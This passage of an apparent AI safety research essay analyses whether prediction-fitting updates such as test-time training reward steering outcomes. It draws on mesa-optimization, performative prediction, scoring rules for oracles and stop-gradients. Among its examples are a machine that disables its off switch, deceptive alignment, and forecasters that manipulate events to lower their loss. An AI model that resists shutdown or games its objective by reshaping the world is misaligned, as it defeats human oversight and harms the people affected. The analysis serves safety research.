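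Davidad accepted the critic's distinction. He wrote that the optimizers in the paper fit an internal representation to the data in the prompt and are not consequentialists. He still thought the result mattered for arguments about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. The paper undercuts the reassuring claim that training is unlikely to find an internal optimization algorithm at all, because it would be an inefficient structure to learn. It does not rule out a different reassurance, that training may favor internal optimizers that optimize only fit over ones that optimize consequences. He predicted that someone would find the consequentialist kind in Decision Transformers, models that predict an agent's next action from the reward it is supposed to reach.

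Chan's objection counts only against the argument's wording. Someone who says that TTT-E2E isn't "really" an optimizer is giving the word their own meaning. But Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world", so one can consistently call TTT-E2E an optimizer and say that its updates lack that feature.

The critic also conceded that if the outer loop has no mechanism for evaluating what different policies do in the world, it will probably produce something that mimics its training data. The critic thought this was unlikely to be dangerous unless somebody couples it with another process that does the optimizing. In the coffee machine, the planner is that process.

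In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the related view that even advanced imitation learners, systems that learn to copy a demonstrator, would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner. These critics thus more or less grant that copying is a harmless objective, but worry about what could form inside a system that gets very good at it.

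### Consequences without foresight

A system can produce consequences without representing them. Hubinger and colleagues write that most organisms, including plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and just follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance. A plant that shades out its neighbors takes their light without estimating what its leaves will do.

REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, works in a comparable way. The system takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, and changes its weights $\theta$ by

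$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability the system gave to that action. Nothing in the formula predicts what an action will do. Actions followed by high reward just become more likely. If disabling a switch tends to bring more reward, and the system stumbles on it often enough, it will end up disabling switches.

So the first premise is false if scoring by consequences means predicting them. Adding "predicted or observed" to the premise fixes this, because outcome optimization as defined earlier also covers results that have already occurred, and both evolution and REINFORCE select on those. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

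Imitation is a harder case for this argument. A model trained only to fit text can write what a power-seeking person would write, if such people appear in the text. A bank robbery plan it copies from a novel may work as well as one that a planner devised, even though training never scored the plan by its results. This is a counterexample to the first premise if that premise is about behavior. The conclusion still holds in its narrow form, because the update pushes the model toward whatever the text contains and would have pushed it the other way on different text. However, the narrow conclusion offers little reassurance when the model is reading a document written by an attacker.

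Davidad made a related point in another discussion. He thinks that a model's safety depends only on the outputs it gives for each input, apart from a few special cases such as attackers who tamper with the weights. On this view, if two models give the same output for every input, a nicer internal algorithm doesn't make one safer than the other. A giant table listing the coffee machine's choice for every situation would not be an optimizer by the 2019 definition, because it doesn't search, but it would disable the switch whenever the machine would.

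He seems right about the table. But the table has to come from somewhere, and it would be odd to find one by accident that reliably disables switches in all sorts of new situations. The argument about updates is best understood as a claim about which models a process tends to produce. We need such a claim because we can't look up every input. Internal structure is limited evidence for it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough for a system to have coherent objectives, but they say it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

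A blunter objection is that the danger depends on how powerful a system's work is, not on how the system produces it. If a predictor can write a working plan for something terrible, it matters little that it did so by prediction. This is a good reason to be careful with very capable predictors, and not to infer that a system is safe because it is only a predictor. But it doesn't bear on whether the updates favor such plans, so the narrow conclusion stands.

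### Whether the search can take a new objective

The commenter nostalgebraist doubted that the layers in the 2022 paper were optimizers even in Chan's sense. Some programs can take the derivative of any function they are given, while others compute one particular function that happens to be the derivative of something. The layers are of the second kind, because they implement a gradient step for squared error and nobody could retarget them toward a different loss.

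In the one-weight example, $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is the correct sum for squared error when the weight starts at zero. For absolute error, the step depends on each $y_i$ only through its sign, so the weight would move to $0.1 \times (1 + 2) = 0.3$ and the prediction for 3 would be 0.9. No setting in the layer changes the first calculation into the second while leaving the rest of the procedure alone, so using absolute error would require a different layer.

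Nostalgebraist thought that "optimizer" becomes meaningless without this requirement, because you can always find some function that a program's behavior maximizes. Hubinger and colleagues make much the same point about bottle caps, which perfectly optimize the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

Chan found this persuasive enough to edit his post, though he wasn't sure how far to take it. He wondered whether it would be enough for a circuit to switch between three losses depending on the prompt, and what to say if no prompt could switch it but a researcher could by changing one number inside the network. He also wondered how much of the circuit you can replace before you have built a new one instead of retargeting the old one. He suspected there might be no clear cutoff.

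People can be retargeted. According to a comment in *Highlights Wentworth, Shah, and Murphy on Retargeting the Search*, they must contain a search process that accepts new objectives, because we give them quite arbitrary jobs and they figure out how to do them. The comment adds that most people mostly run on stored habits and hardly use this process. The discussion treats retargeting as a possible safety method. If researchers could find the search process inside a model and point it at a goal they chose, they would no longer have to worry that training had given it the wrong one, although they would still have to choose a good goal.

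If nostalgebraist is right, the safety argument gets easier for the layers in the paper, because they would have no objective and therefore no dangerous one. TTT-E2E is different because its software computes the gradient of a loss automatically, so a programmer could replace the next-token loss with a fairly small edit. The starting weights might respond badly, because the outer loop prepared them for next-token updates, but the code would still run. So TTT-E2E passes the retargeting test, at least for anyone with access to the code. The second premise then depends on the loss its developers chose, and it would stop being true if they chose one that measured results.

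### Perception and action as one process

A different objection comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* describes the theory as unifying perception, action and learning under a single imperative to minimize a quantity called free energy. Supporters apply it very widely. *The fetus/infant*, an article on how attachment between mothers and infants develops, describes its scope as running from the subcellular to the social. If the theory is right, the second premise looks doubtful, because animals also achieve things in the world by minimizing prediction error.

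The formula is

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,Q(x \mid \phi)\,\|\,P(x \mid o)\,\big] \;-\; \ln P(o)$$

Here $o$ is what the animal senses and $x$ is whatever caused it. $P$ is the animal's model of the world. Its internal states $\phi$ determine $Q$, its current estimate of the causes. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match. The last term is the animal's surprise at what it senses, and it has the same form as a language model's cross-entropy loss.

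Perception changes $\phi$, which brings the estimate closer to what the model implies. Learning changes the model $P$, which can make the same sensation less surprising. Action changes $o$, so that a different sensation arrives. *Normativity of Predictions* contrasts perception, which reduces free energy by changing predictions, with action, which reduces it by changing the information that reaches the model.

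Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold, and it feels cold. Its surprise is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. If it revises the model until cold has a probability of 0.5, the surprise at being cold falls to 0.69. If it instead walks into the sun and feels warm, the surprise falls to 0.11 without any change to the model. Walking into the sun reduces surprise more, so prediction error alone gives a system that can choose freely between the two an incentive to change the world.

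Active inference therefore refutes the careless claim that a system is harmless because all it does is reduce prediction error, but not the more careful second premise that the update changes weights and holds the data fixed. While TTT-E2E reads a document, it varies only the model $P$, so the calculation contains no action that could replace the tokens with ones that are easier to predict. *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* notes that to lower surprise by acting, an animal has to know how its actions change its sensations, e.g. that contracting a certain muscle will excite certain stretch receptors. The gradient step uses no knowledge of how actions would change its input.

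The animal's expectation of warmth is also an unusual prediction because it works as a goal. The animal acts to make it come true and might die if it learned to expect cold instead. TTT-E2E instead corrects expectations that turn out to be wrong. So the objection doesn't weaken the conclusion for a model reading a fixed text, but it is a reason to examine any system that can lower its prediction error by changing what it will later have to predict.

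### Kind or degree

Some people accept most of this argument but object to the phrase "in kind". Chan expected retargetability to have blurry boundaries, as "agent" and "deceptive alignment" do. In a separate discussion, a commenter preferred to think of a spectrum from heuristics to agents, on which many simple heuristics together may amount to an agent that pursues consequences. People who mostly act from habit and occasionally plan would be somewhere in the middle.

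REINFORCE gives a neat way to test this. If you delete the reward $r$ from its formula, what remains is a prediction-fitting update that makes the system's own last action more likely. Now put some reward back, by replacing $r$ with $1 + \beta u$, where $u$ measures how well things turned out and $\beta$ is a dial. Averaged over the actions the system might take, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,(1+\beta u)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a)\big] = \eta\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[u]$$

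The 1 drops out because raising the probability of whatever the system happened to do favors no action over another on average. The remaining term pushes the system toward better results in proportion to $\beta$, so there is no push when $\beta$ is zero and a very small one when it is 0.001.

Both sides can use this example. Having no push is distinct from having any push at all, and it is reasonable to call that a difference in kind. But a system with a weak enough push behaves almost exactly like one with none. The objection that the two differ only in degree is therefore mostly about wording. It would weaken the conclusion only if ordinary prediction-fitting updates turned out to contain a small $\beta$.

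A developer can optimize an outcome without changing the loss. Suppose a developer has a model write many answers, keeps the ones that users liked, and trains the model to predict those. Every update is plain cross-entropy on text that already exists, so the second premise is true of each one. But keeping an answer amounts to setting $r$ to 1 and discarding it amounts to setting $r$ to 0, so on average the procedure is REINFORCE with users' approval as the reward. The scoring by results happens when the developer chooses the data. This objection does weaken the conclusion when someone applies that conclusion to a training process after looking only at the update rule.

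## Learning and steering: what a prediction-fitting update leaves out

A prediction-fitting update would give a model some push toward influencing outcomes if it rewarded the model for making its own later data easier to predict. We can work out exactly whether it does, using the mathematical theory of predictors that influence what they predict.

Such predictors are common. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic app that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions like these performative in *Performative Prediction* (2021), which gives the framework most later work uses.

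The worry is much older. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so spoil itself. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. Suppose that publishing a forecast $p$ leads to an outcome $R(p)$, both between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, at least one forecast satisfies $R(p) = p$ and so comes true after publication. This is because $R(p) - p$ can't be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$, so it must be zero somewhere. Such a forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point of $R$. The argument doesn't guarantee that a learning system will find one, or that it has the lowest loss.

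### Two ways to lower a loss

Perdomo and colleagues start from a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that its own use brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

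The weights now appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data, which leads to two different ideas of a good model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\ell(z;\theta)] \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A model is performatively stable if no other weights would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when we judge each model on the data that model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Retraining on a stable model's data gives no reason to change it, although a different model might have done better on the data it would have produced.

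Now suppose a developer replaces a model $\phi$ with a model $\theta$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new model's risk in two:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\phi)}[\ell(z;\theta)]}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\phi)}[\ell(z;\theta)]\Big)}_{\text{steering}}$$

They admit that this is a tautology, since the added terms cancel. It is useful because it separates two ways to get a low loss. Learning fits the present data better, and steering shifts the data to something easier to predict. For example, a video platform can learn what its users like, or it can push them toward liking what it can already recommend.

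### The missing term

The same split appears in the gradient. Write $p(z;\theta)$ for the probability of data $z$ under $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, so that the risk is a sum (or integral) of $p(z;\theta)\,\ell(z;\theta)$ over all possible data. The product rule gives one term for each factor. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$, both terms are averages over the data:

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)]}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p(z;\theta)]}_{\text{steering}}$$

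*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) derives both terms and points out that the steering term can take the form of REINFORCE, with the data in place of the action and low loss in place of reward. Descending on this term makes easily predicted data more likely.

An ordinary prediction-fitting update treats the data as fixed, so it uses only the learning term and contains no push toward predictable data. When TTT-E2E reads a finished document, the next page doesn't depend on the weights, so $\nabla_\theta \ln p$ is zero and the update's gradient equals the full gradient.

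The steering term is also much harder to compute. We can use a batch of data to work out how well other weights would have predicted that batch, but not what data those weights would have brought about. PerfGD, the algorithm that Izzo and colleagues propose, has to assume that the data come from a known family of distributions, such as mixtures of normal distributions. It then estimates how the distribution will move next from how it moved between earlier versions of the model.

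They did this because they consider the omission a defect. In one example, the stable weight is twice the optimal one, and they argue that aiming for stability misses the main purpose of training, which is a low loss after deployment. That's a reasonable complaint for a bank whose applicants keep adjusting their paperwork to suit its model. But the omission is desirable to someone worried about AI systems that reshape the world to suit an objective.

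### A coin that leans toward the forecast

The difference is easiest to see in an example from Perdomo and colleagues. A coin comes with a feature $x$, which is either 1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true chance is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$$

Here $\mu$ measures how much the feature matters by itself, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much a higher forecast raises the chance of heads. The loss is squared error, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2. The cases $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ are symmetric, so we only need to consider $x = 1$, where the forecast is $0.5 + \theta$ and the true chance of heads is $0.7 + 0.2\theta$.

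Suppose the developer first fits the model to flips from a time when every forecast was 0.5, so that $\theta$ was 0. The chance of heads was 0.7, and the best fit is $\theta = 0.2$. But once people use this model the chance rises to 0.74, and the forecast of 0.7 is slightly off. The forecast and the chance agree only if $0.5 + \theta = 0.7 + 0.2\theta$, which gives the stable point, $\theta = 0.25$. For the optimum, work out the expected loss:

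$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\theta^2 = 0.25 - 0.4\theta + 0.6\theta^2$$

This is lowest at $\theta = 1/3$.

| Weight $\theta$ | Forecast at $x = 1$ | True chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (influence ignored) | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 1/3 (optimal) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points but has a lower loss than the accurate one. Expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the chance of heads, plus the coin's unpredictability, which is the chance of heads times the chance of tails. Exaggerating the forecast adds 0.0044 to the loss by widening the gap, but it also moves the chance of heads further from fifty-fifty, which reduces the loss by 0.0086.

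The learning term at $x = 1$ is twice the gap between forecast and chance, or $1.6\theta - 0.4$. For the steering term, note that the loss is $(0.5-\theta)^2$ after heads and $(0.5+\theta)^2$ after tails. Raising $\theta$ slightly turns some tails into heads, at a rate of $\varepsilon$, so the term is

$$\varepsilon\big[(0.5-\theta)^2 - (0.5+\theta)^2\big] = -2\varepsilon\theta = -0.4\theta$$

At the stable point, the learning term is zero and the steering term is −0.1, so a step on the full gradient would raise $\theta$ past the accurate forecast. At $\theta = 1/3$, the two terms are 0.133 and −0.133, so they cancel.

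Perdomo and colleagues use the name repeated gradient descent for the procedure that takes one learning step, deploys the new model, collects fresh data and steps again. With a learning rate of 0.25, each such step turns $\theta$ into $0.6\theta + 0.1$. Adding the steering term makes it $0.7\theta + 0.1$. Starting from zero:

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
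| Learning only | 0 | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.218 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| Learning and steering | 0 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.219 | 0.253 | 0.324 | 0.333 |

Both rows use the same model, coin and loss. They start out the same because a forecast of 0.5 gives heads and tails the same loss, so changing the coin would not lower the loss.

A learner without the steering term can still change the world a good deal. When $\theta$ goes from 0.2 to 0.25, the expected loss falls by 0.0065. Under Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split, learning accounts for 0.0015 of this and steering for 0.0050. Most of the improvement came from a change in the coin, and the update's gradient has no term for that change. "Steering" can thus mean either this effect or the term in the gradient.

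With $\varepsilon$ set to −0.2, the coin leans away from the forecast, and learning steps settle at $\theta = 1/6$, where the chance of heads is 0.667. That chance started at 0.7, so learning has made the coin harder to predict, and nothing in the updates counteracts this. With the steering term, the steps would stop earlier, at $\theta = 1/7$, where the forecast is slightly wrong but the coin is more predictable.

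### Whether the steps settle down

The coin is well behaved, but repeated learning doesn't always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does under a condition on three numbers:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the weights. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance you would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
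- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the weights change.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's gradient can change when the data or the weights do. (It has nothing to do with the dial $\beta$ in the REINFORCE example.)

If a developer retrains fully on each new distribution, the model converges to a unique stable point whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

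and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the coin, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2. Full retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, so the distance to 0.25 shrinks fivefold each time, as the theorem allows. For single gradient steps Perdomo and colleagues needed a stricter bound. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that later work recovered $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ for suitable step sizes, even when the learner sees only one data point per step.

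Without these conditions, retraining can cycle forever. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0. No forecast is self-consistent here, and the 1954 argument doesn't apply because the outcome changes discontinuously with the forecast.

There is also little to gain from steering when influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable point lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimum, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a platform's performative power as the average distance it can move its users' data by changing its algorithm. The platform's possible gain from steering is at most a constant times this power.

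These theorems don't show that test-time training converges, because the loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex in its weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one way to relax this assumption by measuring sensitivity in terms of changes in predictions instead of weights. The split of the gradient into two terms doesn't require convexity, so it also holds for neural networks.

### Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy

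Some AI safety researchers have proposed building oracles, systems that only answer questions or make forecasts. You might train one with a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that reporting your real beliefs gives the highest expected score. Two examples are negative squared error and the logarithmic score, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss.

The guarantee that proper scoring rules reward honesty depends on a rarely mentioned assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states it explicitly. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Alan Chan dropped this assumption and found that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating the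 world. He also built a simple class of rules that avoid the problem in his model, where audits are possible.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for any strictly proper rule, there is a world that has exactly one self-consistent forecast but where some other forecast scores better. Under mild conditions, if you draw a smooth response function at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at the edge of the range. In 948 simulated random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast missed the true probabilities by a distance of 0.10 on average.

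A better scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, some rules make the error as small as you like, provided you know a limit on the forecaster's influence. But the stakes then have to vary enormously from one probability to another, so a forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near two thirds and cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

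### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what makes a belief rational. One popular answer is that rational beliefs are those that best achieve accuracy. In 2013, Hilary Greaves tested this answer on cases in which beliefs affect the facts.

In the best-known case, Emily is looking at a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, each will come out with a probability of one half. Suppose we score her beliefs by total squared error, so a lower score is better. If she believes her eyes, her error is 0 for the first child and 0.25 for each of the other ten, because she can only give each an even chance of coming out. Her total is 2.5. If she denies that the first child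 is there, her error is 1 for that child and 0 for the others, because she can be certain that they will come. She therefore gets a better score by denying the child in front of her, even though doing so is plainly crazy.

Greaves found that a causal theory of belief choice handles most of her cases well, but that for some of them no such theory matches our intuitions. In this case, a learner with only the learning term matches them. Emily's belief can't make the visible child appear or vanish, so the learning term pushes that belief toward 1, and her beliefs about the other ten children then settle at one half. The bribe works only on a learner that gets credit for how its beliefs affect what happens in the summerhouse.

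Oesterheld and colleagues note that the knowingly false beliefs in Greaves's examples involve several propositions. The coin example shows that such a belief can arise with a single yes-or-no question. Oesterheld and colleagues also connect Greaves's theories to the two kinds of solution. Performative optimality corresponds to an evidential theory, which counts everything that goes along with holding a belief. One of her causal theories leads instead to self-consistent forecasts, if the forecaster treats its forecast as a sign of the outcome and not a cause of it.

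### What a stop-gradient changes

If the scoring rule can't solve the problem, changing what the optimizer treats as given might. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a game in which one player chooses a forecast $p$ to score well against a probability $q$, and the other sets $q$ to $R(p)$, the real chance given that forecast. If each player takes the other's choice as given, the only equilibria are self-consistent forecasts, where $p = q = R(p)$. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the other player's response, it chooses the performative optimum.

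At a resting point $p^*$, the forecast must be the best one against the fixed probability $R(p^*)$. Under a strictly proper rule, the only best forecast against a fixed probability is that probability itself, so $p^* = R(p^*)$.

These results first appeared in a January 2023 post, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. In it, Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical data might produce a model that thinks like the player who takes $q$ as given. Such a model could learn how the world works and learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs, but might never learn to improve its score by changing outcomes, because its forecasts can't change historical data. They don't claim that this is guaranteed, and they warn that a trained model may pursue some other objective when it meets new questions.

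For training that continues on live data, the result depends on where the gradient goes. Let $S(p,y)$ be the score for forecast $p$ when the outcome is $y$. Then in general

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim R(p)}\big[\nabla_p S(p,y)\big] \;\neq\; \nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim R(p)}\big[S(p,y)\big]$$

The left side has the gradient inside the expectation. You find how a slightly different forecast would have scored on each outcome that occurred, then average, without differentiating $R$. For the squared-error score, this average is $2(R(p) - p)$, which pulls the forecast toward the current truth and is zero only when the forecast is self-consistent. The right side averages the score first and then differentiates, so it includes how the outcomes would shift with the forecast. In loss form, the left side is the learning term and the right side is the full gradient. Training on observed outcomes gives the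 left side without an explicit stop-gradient, because an observed outcome is a constant.

Policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, account for a forecast's effect on the outcome, which a prediction-fitting update leaves out. Suppose a forecaster for the biased coin picks at random between $\theta = 0.25$ and $\theta = 1/3$, publishes the forecast, sees its loss, and makes the choices with lower losses more likely. Over many flips, the average losses are 0.1875 for $\theta = 0.25$ and 0.1833 for $\theta = 1/3$, so the forecaster drifts toward the exaggerated forecast. It does this without a model of how the coin responds to forecasts, because trial and error measures the whole result of each choice, including the part that came from changing the coin. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that learning a table of average scores and picking the best entry would have the same effect. An outer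 search that chooses learning algorithms by their total score can also have this effect.

Saying that a system "is trained only to predict accurately" therefore leaves out whether its training rewards steering. Two systems can have the same loss and data stream and still differ in this respect, if one differentiates the loss on each outcome and the other reinforces whichever forecasts did well.

An extreme case is a model that trains on text it has just written, as TTT-E2E does when it writes at length. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3, and samples from those probabilities. Its predictions match its own behavior exactly, as they would with any other probabilities, so the learning term averages to zero whatever the probabilities are. The full gradient would push the model toward writing A every time, which would cut the expected loss from 0.61 to zero. Ordinary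 updates don't push the model toward repetition in this way, but each one still moves the weights a little at random, and these movements can add up.

### A bank run that comes true

Self-consistent forecasts are honest, but that doesn't make them harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them, and the true chance of a run is

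$$R(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. A newspaper that publishes 0.9 tells its readers the truth, but it also helps create a danger that would mostly be absent if it published 0.1.

The starting point determines which of these a learner reaches. If it begins at 0.5 and keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting chance of a crisis, it goes to 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and eventually to 0.1. If it begins at 0.7, it goes to 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and eventually to 0.9. A learner that starts at exactly 0.6 stays there, but any small deviation grows. So an AI that starts with a forecast somewhat above 0.6 ends up with an accurate forecast of a crisis it helped to cause, although no update rewarded it for causing one.

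A forecaster that takes its own influence into account does worse still. Under squared error, announcing a run with certainty gives the lowest expected loss in this example. The true chance of a run is then 0.946 and the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9. If it were good enough at finding the lowest loss, such a forecaster would choose the bank run from any starting point.

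Among oracles that can influence the world, Treutlein and Hudson therefore prefer those with a stop-gradient. These report what they believe and don't choose between self-consistent forecasts to serve a goal. If a question has only one self-consistent answer and that answer is safe, such an oracle may be enough. But Treutlein and Hudson also warn that an oracle might optimize outcomes while finding a self-consistent forecast, with bad consequences. They conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

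## Does a small number of steps limit what the optimization can do?

In the coin example, a learner that got credit for influencing the coin made the same forecast after one step as a learner that didn't. After four steps their weights were still fairly close, at 0.253 and 0.218. This suggests that limiting a model to a few small steps could be a safeguard regardless of what the updates reward, because even updates that favor influencing outcomes might not change the model enough to matter.

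### The most that N steps can move the weights

Each gradient step moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient. If no gradient is longer than $G$, one step covers a distance of at most $\eta G$, and $N$ steps cover at most $N$ times that:

$$\lVert W_N - W_0 \rVert = \eta\,\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1}) \Big\rVert \le \eta N G$$

The double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As an illustration, $\eta = 0.001$, $G = 1$ and $N = 128$ give a distance of at most 0.128. In the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, 88 million weights change during use. If a distance of 0.128 is spread evenly across them, each weight changes by about 0.000014. The distance can reach 0.128 only if all 128 steps point the same way. If the steps are at right angles to one another, the distance grows only with the square root of $N$ and is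 at most about 0.011.

Tandon and colleagues' recipe for their largest model works out to about 160,000 pre-training steps of a million tokens each. Reading a 128K context adds 128 steps of about a thousand tokens each. If pre-training didn't teach a model to manipulate its readers, 128 small steps on a novel seem unlikely to. This is a good argument about abilities the model lacks altogether.

The bound depends on $G$, however, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't keep gradients short. Tandon and colleagues warn that when a step depends on a single token, the gradient can easily explode by chance, which is one reason they average over 1K tokens. A developer can enforce a limit by clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length.

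The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common alternative, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so every weight moves by roughly $\eta$ per step even if its gradient is tiny. With 88 million weights and $\eta = 0.001$, a single Adam step can have a length of about 9.4, while a plain gradient descent step with the gradient's norm clipped at 1 has a length of at most 0.001. We can therefore infer little from the number of steps without knowing how the optimizer sets their size.

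### The steps add up

TTT-E2E takes one step per 1K tokens, so the number of steps grows with the length of the text. A text of a million tokens would take about a thousand steps, and any text the model generates would add more.

Developers also have a reason to want more steps. When Tandon and colleagues tried larger batches, and so fewer steps, performance got significantly worse. On 8K texts, a batch of 8K meant the model made no updates at all, and it lost nearly all its advantage over the plain sliding-window model. Batches smaller than 1K made poor use of the hardware and were less stable. They chose the number of steps to balance performance and practicality, and a future design with better hardware support might well take more.

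The total distance also depends on whether the weights are reset between texts. TTT-E2E resets them to their starting values for each new text, so the distance starts again from zero. If a developer kept the adapted weights instead, the bound after $M$ texts would be $\eta N G M$. A thousand texts of 128K tokens would add 128,000 steps, not far below the number in pre-training, though each step would use about a thousandth as many tokens.

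Developers may be tempted to keep the updated weights from one text to the next. Tandon and colleagues describe earlier work on a robot that trained itself on video of its workstation, where not resetting the weights led to a much larger improvement. They also remark that people don't reset their minds between problems. A limit on steps per text therefore does much less to restrict the optimization without a rule that the weights must be reset between texts, and a developer could drop that rule without changing the update itself.

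### A small move can change a lot

The coffee machine began disabling the switch after an update raised its estimated chance of being switched off from 5% to 20%. An increase from 9.9% to 10.1% would have been enough, because its two plans score the same at 10%. Any system that picks the best of several options has thresholds like this, and a language model that always writes its most probable token has such a threshold at every token.

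Depth can also magnify small changes. If ten layers each multiply their input by 1, raising every multiplier to 1.1 makes the output grow by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. Normalization layers restrain this effect in real networks, but the change in behavior still depends on how sensitive the model is to its weights. If behavior changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in weights, then $N$ steps, which move the weights by at most $\eta N G$, can change behavior by at most $L\eta N G$. A small $\eta N G$ therefore guarantees a small change in behavior only if $L$ isn't huge, and for a large network we usually have no useful limit on $L$.

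A method from June 2026 shows how much a single update can do. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* introduced TTT-NTP, which updates a model before it answers without taking a series of gradient steps. The model reads the prompt once. At selected MLP blocks, it records the inputs $X$ to the block's last matrix $W$, along with targets $Y$ that it computes from the same layer's internal state one token later. It then looks for the change to $W$ that best maps the inputs to the targets, with a penalty on large changes:

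$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \lVert Y - (W + \Delta W)X \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

This problem has an exact solution. With $R = Y - WX$ for the error before the update,

$$\Delta W = R X^\top \big(X X^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

The method adds a scaled version of $\Delta W$ to the weights, generates the answer and then restores the original matrix. It has no step count to limit, but the penalty limits the size of $\Delta W$. Leaving the matrix unchanged would give a loss of $\lVert R \rVert^2$, and the best solution can't have a higher loss, so $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is at most $\lVert R \rVert / \sqrt{\lambda}$.

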